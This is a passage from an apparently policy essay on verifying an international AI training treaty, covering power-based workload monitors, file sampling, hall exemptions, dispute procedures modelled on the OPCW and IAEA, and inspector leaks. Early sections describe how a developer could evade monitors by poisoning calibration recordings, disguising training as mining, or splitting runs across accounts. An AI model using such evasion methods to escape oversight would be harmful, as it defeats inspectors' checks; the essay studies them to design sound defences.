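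Power readings could do some of the classifying, but they work best when tenants declare everything they run. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a monitor to recognize a chip's permitted work and flag anything else. It detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with declared AI work, typically within three seconds. But it also raised an alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms were correct, because the work was undeclared, but at a rented site they would lead inspectors to customers doing no AI work, such as a weather service or a film studio.

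To prevent this, every tenant would have to declare each type of job and let inspectors record an example, which reveals its pattern of use. One recording would not be enough, because in Kimpson's tests a reference from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

A cheat could also hide training by slipping examples of it into the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training, or 90 seconds in total, made the monitor miss all of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and a site with 2,000 tenants would be much harder to monitor.

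Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't need a recording from each tenant, because it learned from examples of training, ordinary AI use and non-AI work. They tested it on training disguised as cryptocurrency mining or scientific calculations, among other tricks. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. Against evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%, so inspectors should keep the current version secret from tenants.

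A tenant can change its own software but normally can't falsify the chip's readings. The provider might be able to, so this check works best when inspectors suspect a tenant and trust the provider. If the tenant and provider might be working together, inspectors need readings from tamper-resistant hardware or from their own meters.

### Storing customers' files

To rerun jobs later, someone has to keep the prompts and files. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, so the main objection is confidentiality. Some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored, and a treaty could force them to withdraw that option. Courts and police could also demand an archive kept for inspectors, much as a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

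The provider could keep the files from only a small sample of jobs. Each job would produce a hash, and the inspectorate would choose 0.1% of the hashes without knowing whose they were. The provider would keep the files for the chosen jobs and delete the rest. If customers ran 200,000 jobs a month, it would keep the files from about 200. The inspectorate should choose only after a job has finished, because a provider that knew in advance which jobs were in the sample could comply on those and cheat on the others.

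Encrypting the stored files with the customer's own key would protect them from thieves and the provider's staff. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting customers keep their own logs, which would suit large organisations such as hospitals. In either case, a cheating customer could claim to have lost the key or the file. Inspectors should expect some accidental losses. If customers lost 1% of their records, a sample of 200 random chip-hours would contain about two gaps. If the hidden 7,900-chip run had no usable records, the same sample would contain more than 30 gaps, and inspectors could investigate the accounts responsible.

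### What separate halls and exemptions would hide

**Separate halls for large AI work** would keep inspectors away from most tenants. The provider would put large jobs in halls with fast links and everyone else in halls where only small groups of chips have them. Five average tenants would fit into one group of 128 chips. Inspectors could then check cables in the ordinary halls and save the audit machine for the halls with large jobs. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that better long-distance training methods could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. Slow links between groups would make this harder, but inspectors would have to review the limit on link speed as the methods improved.

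**Exempting certain kinds of customer** from inspection is the riskiest choice. If inspectors never looked at hospital accounts, a developer could rent 7,900 chips in a hospital's name and finish a forbidden training run within a year.

**A size threshold** is safer because it limits what an exempt account can do. A hospital limited to 100 chips would need 79 years to reach 10^26 operations. But a developer could get there in one year by opening 79 such accounts and using them together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists splitting work across accounts, providers or clusters as a way to evade classification. The provider could check who really controls a sample of small accounts and look for heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated ones. These checks would expose some small tenants' identities, but not their files.

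Baker and colleagues propose a similar exemption for customers who send small amounts of data to a model. Such customers could simply confirm their own use, and a large violation would need an impractical number of them to lie. But they might not notice if the provider answered their prompts with a smaller model than it claimed. The provider could then use the saved chip time for something else.

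The threshold also has to match the treaty's limit. A 100-chip account could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 289 days. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and they count chips in the same place together. Their rule would therefore cover the whole hypothetical site, including a tenant with a single chip.

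Consent clauses would require tenants to agree to inspection when they rent AI chips. This would address some contract disputes, but a hospital can't consent on its patients' behalf. If tenants could refuse inspection and keep their chips, those violating the treaty would refuse. Tenants who refuse should therefore be limited to ordinary processors or to small groups of AI chips with slow connections to other computers.

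**Notifying tenants after an inspection** lets them complain or warn their own customers. A fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, would give inspectors time to follow up before a guilty tenant found out. Notifying only the tenants under suspicion would tip them off, so the provider should send the same notice, after the same delay, to every tenant whose files the audit machine opened. The notice should give the inspection date, the type of file and whether any person saw the contents, without naming other tenants.

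## Settling disputes over what may be withheld

Any right to keep secrets from inspectors can also be used to hide a violation. For example, a cover over a rack can protect an unusual cooling system or hide undeclared chips, and an inspector cannot tell which. A company hiding chips will give the same reason for the cover as an honest one. Inspectors can't settle the question by looking underneath, because that is what the company objects to.

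The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states protect confidential information however they think necessary, provided that they still demonstrate compliance. The rules on challenge inspections (Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) add that a state may not use its legal grounds for limiting access to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' concern by other means.

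### What happens on the day

Suppose inspectors at the hypothetical site want to examine 20 racks that the developer has covered. An AI treaty could set out these steps:

1. The company marks the racks as sensitive at the briefing before inspectors enter.
2. It gives a reason from a list in the treaty, such as a secret cable layout, without describing the secret.
3. Both sides write down the question that inspectors need to answer, such as whether the racks hold undeclared AI chips.
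4. The company offers another way to answer it.
5. The team accepts the offer, narrows its request or records that it could not verify the point.

Step 3 keeps the dispute focused on what inspectors need to know. If they only need to know about the chips, they could narrow their request to the serial numbers and leave the cables covered.

Part X suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance. Baker and colleagues list other evidence that a data centre could provide, including power measurements, camera footage and a comparison of the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors interview staff at neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety.

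| What the company withholds | Question | Other proof | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered racks | Do they hold undeclared chips? | Serial numbers under a raised corner, and a power reading | A few chips could sit among permitted equipment |
| A locked room | Does it hold a computing cluster? | A look from the doorway, and the building plans | Equipment out of sight of the door |
| Training logs | Did the run pass the limit? | A yes-or-no answer from the audit machine | The company may have falsified the logs from the start |
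| A researcher's notes | Did anyone test a banned method? | An interview on agreed subjects | The researcher may lie or not know |

The proofs for the last two rows are weaker because a company can falsify a record more easily than it can hide the electricity that thousands of chips use.

### How nuclear negotiators divided the decision

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widened inspectors' access, contains a similar duty. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text. A state that cannot open certain locations outside its nuclear sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA "without delay, through other means". If inspectors want environmental samples from a place the state cannot open, an adjacent location may suffice. The Protocol allows no such substitute for a place on a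 declared nuclear site, where the state can only ask for managed access. An AI treaty could similarly let a company offer a substitute for entry to an ordinary office but not to a declared data centre.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how states argued for months about which reasons would justify managed access. Germany wanted to include classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label anything as classified, and the negotiators left the term out. But they accepted "commercially sensitive" information, a label that an AI developer could apply to almost everything in the building.

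The Protocol limits that excuse by dividing the decision. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but the IAEA decides which checks are necessary. Managed access must not prevent the checks needed for "credible assurance" that nothing at the location is undeclared. This division suits AI well, because a company knows better than inspectors what its competitors would want, while the inspectors are better placed to judge what evidence would convince them.

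Inspectors already on a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice or less, but neither the Protocol nor the negotiating record explains how the two sides should agree on covers in that time. States may name the likely places in advance. This worked easily in field trials, where inspectors reached the places they asked for within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

### How exemptions change the odds

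The hidden 7,900-chip run would take up at least two of the site's 20 halls. Suppose it occupies two, and inspectors choose five halls at random and recognise the run if they enter either one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the general formula for this kind of draw. Here it becomes:

1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.45

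If the company may exempt any two halls from inspection, it will exempt the ones used for the prohibited run, and inspectors will never find the run. Allowing only one exemption helps, but the result depends heavily on when the company must name the hall.

| Rule | Chance of finding the run |
|---|---|
| No exemptions | 45% |
| One hall, named before the draw | 26% |
| One hall, named after the draw, with no replacement | 5% |
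| Two halls, named before or after the draw | 0% |
| Two halls, named before the draw; both always face another check that catches the run 30% of the time | 30% |
| The same, with a check that catches it 90% of the time | 90% |
| Two halls, named after the draw; only halls that inspectors drew face the 90% check | 40% |

If the other check caught 90% of violations, a guilty company would leave both halls in the draw and accept a 45% risk of being caught rather than use its exemptions. The other check therefore has to catch the run at least 45% of the time, or exemptions will help cheats. It must also cover every exempt hall, including those inspectors would not have drawn.

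Rerunning samples of a hall's training records on the audit machine might be good enough. *SciCheck* (2026) tested a similar check on training runs in which a forger had skipped some of the work. If a tenth of a run was false, ten random reruns should have passed at most about 35% of such runs. In one test on a small image-recognition network, 22 of 45 passed, mostly because the draws happened to miss the false segments. The check still caught about half, slightly better than the hall draw. Inspectors could easily add reruns, but they would also need power readings to find work that is missing from the records.

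The company must also be unable to ask for another draw. If it could blame a power failure and cancel one visit whenever inspectors drew a hall used for the run, they would have to draw such a hall twice in a row, and their chance of finding the run would fall from 45% to 20%. Karamuk and colleagues calculate a similar effect when inspectors check 100 items out of 1,000, ten of which are bad. A cheat escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, but 88% of the time if it can secretly make five draws and show only the one most favorable to it.

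One proposed solution is for the data's owner to register a fixed list before a public network of computers produces the random number that selects the sample. Any selected item that the owner fails to produce counts as a failure, and the owner cannot start again under a new name. This means that a genuine technical fault can cause the owner to fail the audit. A gentler rule for data centres would be that, if a power cut interrupts an inspection, inspectors keep the same five halls and return once the power is back. A public random number would also protect the company, because inspectors couldn't pretend that they had chosen its most secret hall by chance.

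### Limiting exemptions across a country

A limit for each site is not enough. A company that exempted one hall at each of ten similar sites would have 50,000 unchecked chips, enough to repeat the developer's 69-day run if it could link them well.

The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s capped exemptions for each country. A state could exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with uranium counting for less the lower its enrichment. It could also exempt certain reactors that each produced less than three megawatts, up to a combined six megawatts.

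An AI treaty could likewise limit each country to 5,000 exempt chips. Those chips would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, but less than six days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Under a limit that low, no hall should be exempt without another check.

### Who should decide

| Who decides | Time | Who learns the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Minutes | Nobody | Cannot tell whether the secret is real |
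| Technical referee | Hours | One or two people | Both sides have to trust the referee |
| National authority | Hours | Its own officials | May protect its own company |
| Panel after the visit | Weeks or months | Panel members, if they examine the item | The violation may be over by then |

The team leader should decide whether the alternative proof is good enough, as the IAEA does under the Protocol. The leader doesn't need to judge whether the cable layout is a secret. This is quick and exposes nothing, but the leader cannot force the company to lift a cover and can only record the result.

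A technical referee could look under the cover and answer the written question with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Part X doesn't provide for a referee, though its rule on admitting a single inspector comes close. American judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it.

Both sides would approve a pool of referees in advance, and the referees would accept the same secrecy and employment rules as the clean team. Referees are best suited to disputes over physical objects, because counting chips under a cover reveals little about how the company trains its models. To judge whether a training method breaks a research ban, a referee would have to learn the method, so the audit machine should try to answer such questions first. If either side fears bribery, two referees could inspect the disputed item separately, and the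 team would treat a disagreement between them as "cannot tell".

The national authority should not have the final word, since its own government may be under suspicion. But it can settle some disputes before they reach anyone else by having the company remove any cover that the authority's officials think is unnecessary.

**A panel after the visit** has more time to hear arguments, but it may take too long to form. Under the IAEA's standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If either step takes more than 30 days, a party may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrator. Sixty days could pass before the panel existed, and by then a 69-day training run would be nearly finished. The IAEA's Board of Governors can therefore demand urgent action during a dispute. A panel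 would be more useful for settling principles, such as whether companies may keep covering a certain type of equipment.

The best arrangement is probably for the inspection leader to judge the developer's proof and call a referee if it falls short. A panel could hear complaints later without delaying the inspection.

### Deadlines and sealed evidence

Under Part X, a host benefits from prolonging a dispute. A 24-hour argument about one room uses up more than a quarter of the 84-hour visit, and inspectors can't extend the visit without the host's agreement. An AI treaty should pause the visit's time limit during a dispute. It might give the company one hour to state its reason and six hours to produce other proof, and give a referee 24 hours to answer.

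The treaty must also specify what happens if a dispute isn't settled by the deadline. Under Part X, if the two sides can't agree on the boundary of a chemical site within 72 hours, the host's version takes effect. That is tolerable because the host's boundary must enclose the whole area that the accusing state asked for. A similar default for covered racks would let the company keep them covered just by waiting. If the company has offered nothing by the deadline, the team should record the point as unverified.

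The two sides would have sealed the logs when notice arrived. Before arguing about the covered racks, they should seal the racks too and point a camera at the seals. Sealing a rack doesn't preserve the chips' working memory, so the company would first have to save an encrypted copy of whatever was running.

### Whether refusal should count against the company

Inspectors can report a refusal without accusing anyone. Under Part X, their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. The IAEA's Board can go further and report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Board doesn't have to prove a diversion, but before reporting the state it must consider how much assurance the inspections did provide and give the state every reasonable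 opportunity to supply more. The Additional Protocol also bars the IAEA from drawing conclusions about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it.

A company could object that treating a refusal as any evidence of a violation punishes honest secrecy. The developer with the most valuable methods has the most reason to refuse, so it may look guiltier than a competitor with no valuable secrets to protect. Inspectors from a rival state could also demand information they don't need, just to get a refusal on the record.

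The objection is strong when the company has refused only one request. In a hypothetical case, suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites are breaking the rules, and that 80% of the guilty sites and 20% of the honest ones refuse to uncover something. Then 40 guilty sites and 190 honest ones would refuse, so only about 17% of the sites that refused would be guilty.

Refusing every alternative proof is much more suspicious than refusing only the original request. If 60% of 50 guilty sites did this but only 2% of 950 honest ones, 30 guilty sites and 19 honest ones would refuse, so 61% of those refusing would be guilty. Any inference against a company should therefore depend on whether it rejected reasonable alternatives, and secrecy alone should not count against it. The report should include the company's explanation, and a panel should be able to strike out a refusal if the inspectors' request was unnecessary.

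This doesn't fully answer the objection, because 19 of the 49 sites would still be innocent. Some secrets also have no safe substitute, since even a yes-or-no answer would reveal them. A point recorded as unverified should lead to more checks before any penalties.

One such response is to stop the unverified work. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires operators to switch off AI chips if the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance about their use, and inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. The company keeps its secret but loses the use of the hardware. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, turning off two halls would cost $480,000 a day. If the halls served the cloud provider's other customers, about 400 average tenants would lose their chips over someone else's dispute, so the provider should have to move their work elsewhere first. A shutdown also does not show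 inspectors what the chips did the day before.

Stronger penalties depend on governments. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the OPCW has handled many shortcomings through informal clarification and technical help, and that states can take grave cases to the Security Council or the General Assembly. After the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended Syria's privileges, but stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Syria's supporter Russia has a veto (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI treaty that left every response to the Council could do little about a refusal by an American or Chinese company that had its government's backing.

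## Investigating a leak and holding the inspector responsible

Suppose six months after an inspection of the hypothetical site, a competitor releases a model that seems to use the developer's unpublished method for filtering training data. The developer suspects an inspector who read the filtering code. Under rules like the OPCW's, the developer would have to persuade a government to complain, and the inspectorate would then investigate its own employee.

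### How the OPCW handles a suspected leak

Section D of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex covers leaks in six short paragraphs. The organisation's policy on confidentiality, which OPCW (2019) sets out in full, adds the details:

1. A member state sends the Director-General a written allegation, if possible with the time, place and likely damage. The Director-General must then investigate. A complaint isn't necessary if there are already facts that support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules.
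2. After a preliminary review, the Director-General either drops the case or continues. A serving employee under suspicion may lose access to files, pay or the right to work.
3. Investigators examine records and interview staff, but may not coerce anyone. If they need more than three months, the Director-General reports on their progress.
4. The Director-General writes a full report for those directly involved and an edited one for any other member state that asks.
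5. If the report finds a breach, the Director-General disciplines the person responsible. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future OPCW jobs or a cut in their financial benefits.
6. In a serious case, the Director-General may waive the person's immunity, which is their legal protection from national courts.
7. A state that is unhappy with the report can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission.

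A company cannot start this process. It could informally report a suspected leak to the Director-General, but only a state's allegation makes an investigation compulsory. Investigators may consult the company if a state nominates it, but the company has no right to the full report. A developer that rents chips abroad could ask either its own government or the host government to make the allegation, but the host might be reluctant if a local competitor had benefited from the leak.

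The policy makes some misconduct easier to prove. A "breach" is any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or result. A "violation" can be a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody outside learns anything. An AI inspectorate with the same rule could punish an inspector for taking notes out of the locked store without proving that a competitor read them.

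The Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision, but the policy has no such option for a dispute between a state and the OPCW. The commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

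Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that negotiators preferred to rely on safeguards and investigations because the states that fund the organisation would ultimately have to pay any large damages awards.

### Why inspectors have immunity, and who can lift it

Without immunity, a government that disliked an inspector's findings could arrest the inspector. In October 2019 Iran briefly held an IAEA inspector and took the inspector's travel documents, saying that an alarm for explosives had gone off at the entrance to its Natanz enrichment plant. The IAEA disputed Iran's account. A company could also pressure inspectors by suing them. For example, a developer that had hidden a training run might accuse the inspector who found it of stealing trade secrets.

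An inspector's protection depends on when and why they acted. The table gives the usual position under the Chemical Weapons Convention and similar agreements.

| Act | Protection | What a prosecutor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anything done while on an inspection in the host country | Close to a diplomat's, and covers most private acts | An explicit waiver |
| Official work at other times | Immunity for official acts | A waiver |
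| Official work done before leaving the organisation | The same immunity, with no end date | A waiver |
| Selling a remembered method after leaving | None, because this is a private act | A national law that makes it a crime |

The immunity belongs to the organisation, so an inspector can't give it up. Under the Convention, the Director-General may waive it if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the treaty's work. A stricter United Nations rule from 1946 gives the Secretary-General a duty as well as a right to waive immunity in such cases. An AI treaty could copy that duty and let the inspectorate's governing council decide whether to waive immunity if the suspect is the head of the organisation.

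A court and an inspectorate may disagree about whether an act was official. Several companies in Malaysia sued a UN expert on judicial independence for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that the expert was immune, and that national courts must give great weight to the Secretary-General's view of what counts as official work. An AI inspectorate could therefore help a prosecutor by stating that selling a company's methods was not part of an inspector's job.

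The OPCW policy makes waivers difficult in another way. The Director-General may consider one only after establishing who was responsible for a serious breach and that it caused damage. But the OPCW's investigators cannot search a home or obtain bank records. The police can, but they may need a waiver first. An AI treaty could solve this with two waivers, one to let police search for evidence once the preliminary review had found a case to answer, and a second to allow a prosecution.

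After a waiver, some country has to take the case. The U.S. government says the injured state could prosecute the employee or sue for damages. More than one country could claim the case if, for example, a Brazilian inspector living in the Netherlands read an American company's files and then took a job in Singapore. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) left this problem for further study, and the 2019 policy still leaves it to member states to decide case by case. If the suspect lives in a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can only encourage that country to act.

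According to the U.S. government, staff secrecy agreements have a five-year limit because the information was expected to lose much of its value to outsiders by then. The Annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date, but it is harder to enforce without a signed contract.

### The American prison penalty

Section 6744 in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* makes it a crime for current or former American officials to disclose confidential business information obtained through chemical inspections. Subsection (d) sets a maximum of five years in prison, and the offender may also forfeit property. Subsection (f) applies the whole section to employees of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat.

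The section doesn't mention immunity. An OPCW inspector who leaked an American company's formula during a visit would commit a crime under subsection (d), but under the Convention an American court could not try the inspector without a waiver. Congress passed the section in 1998, a year after the United States joined the Convention, and under American law a later statute can override a treaty. But courts avoid reading a statute that way if they reasonably can, so it is more likely that the crime exists but prosecutors must wait for a waiver. The penalty would still be useful because the United States would have a suitable charge ready when the waiver came.

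The wording leaves other gaps. The penalty covers only people who wilfully disclose information they know they are not allowed to disclose, so an inspector who carelessly lost a laptop would escape it. Subsection (d) includes former American officials, but subsection (f) refers only to "employees" of the Technical Secretariat. A former inspector could argue that the penalty no longer applied, even though inspectors are most likely to join a competitor in the years after they leave. An AI law should explicitly cover former inspectors and specify how the crime fits with immunity.

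### When courts have looked past an organisation's immunity

A company might try to sue the inspectorate itself. The European Court of Human Rights' 1999 decision in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* offers some hope. Two contractors at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt claimed that German law made them employees of the agency. German courts refused to hear the case because the agency was immune. The European court accepted that refusal, but said an important factor was whether the men had another reasonable way to protect their rights. They did, because the agency had an appeals board and they could also sue the firms that had hired them out.

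Belgium's highest court went further in 2009. It let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because the organisation's own appeals body was not independent enough. A company whose secrets had leaked could make a similar argument against an inspectorate that accepted complaints only from states. It might still lose, because in 2013 the European court upheld the UN's immunity in a case about the Srebrenica massacre, even though the victims' relatives had no other way to bring a claim against the UN.

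The main US case on the immunity of international organisations is *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had lent money for a coal-fired power plant in India, and local farmers and fishermen sued it over pollution. A 1945 law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that they get the immunity governments have today, which does not cover commercial activities in the United States. The plaintiffs eventually lost because lower courts found that their case was not based on commercial activity in the United States.

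Treaty inspection is not a commercial activity, so *Jam* would probably not help an AI company much. The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it broader immunity. Even if a court heard the case, the inspectorate might owe nothing under a clause like the OPCW's. An AI treaty that keeps both protections should at least let companies complain to an independent panel, which would also make courts in Europe less likely to set the immunity aside.

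### The OPCW's Douma inquiry

The OPCW used its procedure after a leak about an April 2018 attack that killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Its fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May 2019 an activist group's website published an internal engineering assessment that contradicted the mission, arguing that two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air.

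The OPCW hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people between July 2019 and February 2020. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes their findings. "Inspector A", who wrote the assessment, had given university professors a USB drive that supposedly held only public material, but the investigators found files on it from the OPCW's most sensitive category. Inspector A had also sent drafts through a personal Gmail account and shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. "Inspector B" had discussed highly protected information with staff after leaving the organisation.

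The investigators called both inspectors' breaches deliberate and serious, but could not determine who sent the assessment to the website. Both inspectors had refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name the people who had received copies. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

Inspector B, the chemist Brendan Whelan, challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (Al-Bab, 2026), a blog post highly critical of Whelan, reports that the judges found the OPCW had not followed due process. They awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought, but did not rule on what happened in Douma. Whelan (2026) says that the OPCW had banned him from working there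 for life and that the tribunal ordered it to reverse the ban.

An AI inspectorate could face the same problems with evidence and fairness as the OPCW did in this case. Investigators could prove that files had ended up on the wrong drive, but could not trace the last step of the leak. Nearly six years after the inquiry, the OPCW lost in court over its procedure. Its policy lets the Director-General punish former staff without asking the disciplinary committee for a recommendation. An AI inspectorate could defend its punishments more easily if an independent panel heard the accused first.

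Whelan also says he had written to the Director-General about toxicologists' findings that were missing from the final report, and that the Director-General's office told colleagues not to engage with him. The OPCW says he had agreed to the interim report and had not seen most of the later evidence. Whoever is right, inspectors who think a finding is wrong need someone inside the organisation who is required to answer them, or some will take confidential files elsewhere.

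The dispute was about the mission's conclusions, and no competitor gained a manufacturing method, so this was not a commercial theft. Publication also alerted the OPCW to the leak, whereas someone who sold a training recipe would want to keep the sale secret.

### How intelligence services used the inspections in Iraq

In Iraq, the people misusing the inspections worked for governments. The *Washington Post* reported in March 1999 that American intelligence services had spent about three years using UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Without UNSCOM's knowledge, they had hidden equipment in the system that sent video from its monitoring cameras. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation, with help from several governments, to find out where Iraq was hiding weapons.

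Punishing individual inspectors would not have prevented this, because the agents were following their governments' orders. The case is another reason to vet technicians as strictly as inspectors. The American services wanted military communications, and nothing in the report suggests that they took trade secrets. But a government that can hide a listening device in a camera system could use the same method to help its own AI companies.

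Governments can also disclose information that an inspectorate is meant to protect. According to Al-Bab, in April 2018 Russia's foreign minister publicly read from a confidential laboratory report for the OPCW's investigation of the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal. He suggested that another chemical had poisoned them, but the laboratory had found that chemical in a control sample. If a state seems responsible for a leak, the OPCW policy is to ask that state to help the investigation and take legal action itself, but a government that had ordered the leak would be unlikely to prosecute its own officials. The Director-General can also raise the matter with the Executive Council.

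The public record is a poor guide to how often inspectors steal or leak trade secrets. The OPCW keeps its investigations confidential, and a company that has lost a secret may prefer not to tell its investors.

### Proving that a competitor didn't find the method itself

AI developers often arrive at similar ideas independently. When DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's o1 model. American trade secret law protects the owner against theft but allows a competitor to work out the same thing independently.

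A resemblance between a competitor's method and one that inspectors saw can be weak evidence of a leak. Suppose inspectors see 100 unpublished methods in a year. Competitors work out 30 of them independently and get one more through an inspector. Only one of the 31 methods that competitors now have, or about 3%, was leaked.

An arbitrary detail is much better evidence. The developer's data filter might use an odd cut-off value that an independent team would choose only 1% of the time. If a leaked copy always kept that value, the chance that a matching method came from the inspector would be:

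1 ÷ (1 + 30 × 0.01) = 0.77

This assumes that nobody else leaked the method. The developer's employees and suppliers may also know the cut-off value, and there are usually far more of them than inspectors.

Dated records can help an honest competitor clear itself. Each developer could regularly file digital fingerprints of its research notes with a neutral office. If a dispute arose, the competitor could open the relevant notes to an audit machine, which would report whether they described the method before the inspection. A competitor that started work only after the inspection would not necessarily be guilty, but it would have more to explain.

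### Logs, marked copies and separate versions

The OPCW records every time a staff member opens a confidential computer file, and its internal oversight office audits how the organisation protects confidential information. Member states must also say, on request, whom they have shown information from the OPCW. Records of who opened or printed a file can quickly shorten a list of suspects. When the FBI investigated the leak of a US National Security Agency report to a news website in 2017, an audit found that six people had printed the report, and one of them had emailed the website from a work computer. That person later pleaded guilty.

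Logs are more useful once someone suspects a leak. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, said it began to suspect theft after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of a circuit board made for Uber. It then checked its records and found that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. An inspector who reads a file for an hour as part of the job leaves no such unusual record. And if two members of a clean team examine every secret together, the log for any leaked secret will name at least two people who saw it.

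Marked copies can narrow the search further. The system gives each reader a slightly different version of a document, with changes that don't affect its meaning, such as the order of two items in a list. Suppose six inspectors each receive a version in which the system has chosen randomly between two wordings at several places. If part of a version leaks, investigators compare it with all six. The table shows the chance that at least one of the five innocent inspectors' versions matches it by accident.

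| Marked places that survive in the leaked text | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

Marks must never change a number or an instruction that inspectors need, because the company could then mislead them and claim the change was a security measure. Marking a file changes its digital fingerprint, so a marked copy will not match the record the company sealed earlier. The audit machine should check the original file against that record, then confirm that each reader's copy differs from the original only in the agreed places.

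The company should not know which inspector has which version. Otherwise it could leak a copy itself and blame an inspector whose findings it disliked. A machine in the inspection room could assign versions at random and keep the list locked under both sides' seals until the inspectorate opens an investigation. A match would still identify only the copy that leaked and not the person who leaked it, since somebody may have photographed an honest inspector's screen.

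None of this works well when an inspector leaks from memory. An inspector can explain a training method in a few sentences of their own, which won't contain any of the marks. Two inspectors could also compare their copies and remove the differences. The best remaining evidence might be a payment, a message or an unexplained job offer, and only the police may be able to obtain it.

The amount of proof required should therefore depend on the penalty. A 77% chance that an inspector leaked a method is a good reason to keep the inspector on full pay but away from other companies' secrets during an investigation. The 23% chance that the inspector is innocent is far too high for a prison sentence or a lifetime ban.

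## Compensating the company

Under rules like the OPCW's, a company whose secrets leak can't collect damages from the inspectorate, and immunity may prevent it from suing the inspector. Section 6713 of the U.S. Code, part of the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets the company instead sue the American government for what an international inspector did. The government then tries to recover the money from those responsible. There seems to be no public record of a lawsuit under this section, so nobody knows how judges would apply it.

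### A $2 billion claim under American law

Suppose the section covered AI inspections. The hypothetical developer believes that an inspector passed its method for filtering training data to a foreign competitor, and puts its loss at $2 billion. The claim would go as follows:

1. The developer tells the State Department, as the national authority, that it intends to sue. The case can't proceed for a year, but that year doesn't count towards any deadline for suing.
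2. During the year, the State Department must try diplomacy and any other remedies it thinks appropriate. It might ask the inspectorate to investigate or the competitor's government to pay.
3. If that fails, the developer goes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. It argues that the leak was a "taking" of its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation.
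4. The developer makes a first showing that an inspector, or another official of the inspectorate, divulged or took the secret without authorisation. It needs enough evidence to win if the government offered no answer.
5. The government then has to disprove the claim.

In deciding whether the developer has made its first showing, the court must consider five factors, among other things:

- the value of the information
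- how available it already was
- how far it is based on patents, trade secrets or other protected intellectual property
- its significance
- whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection

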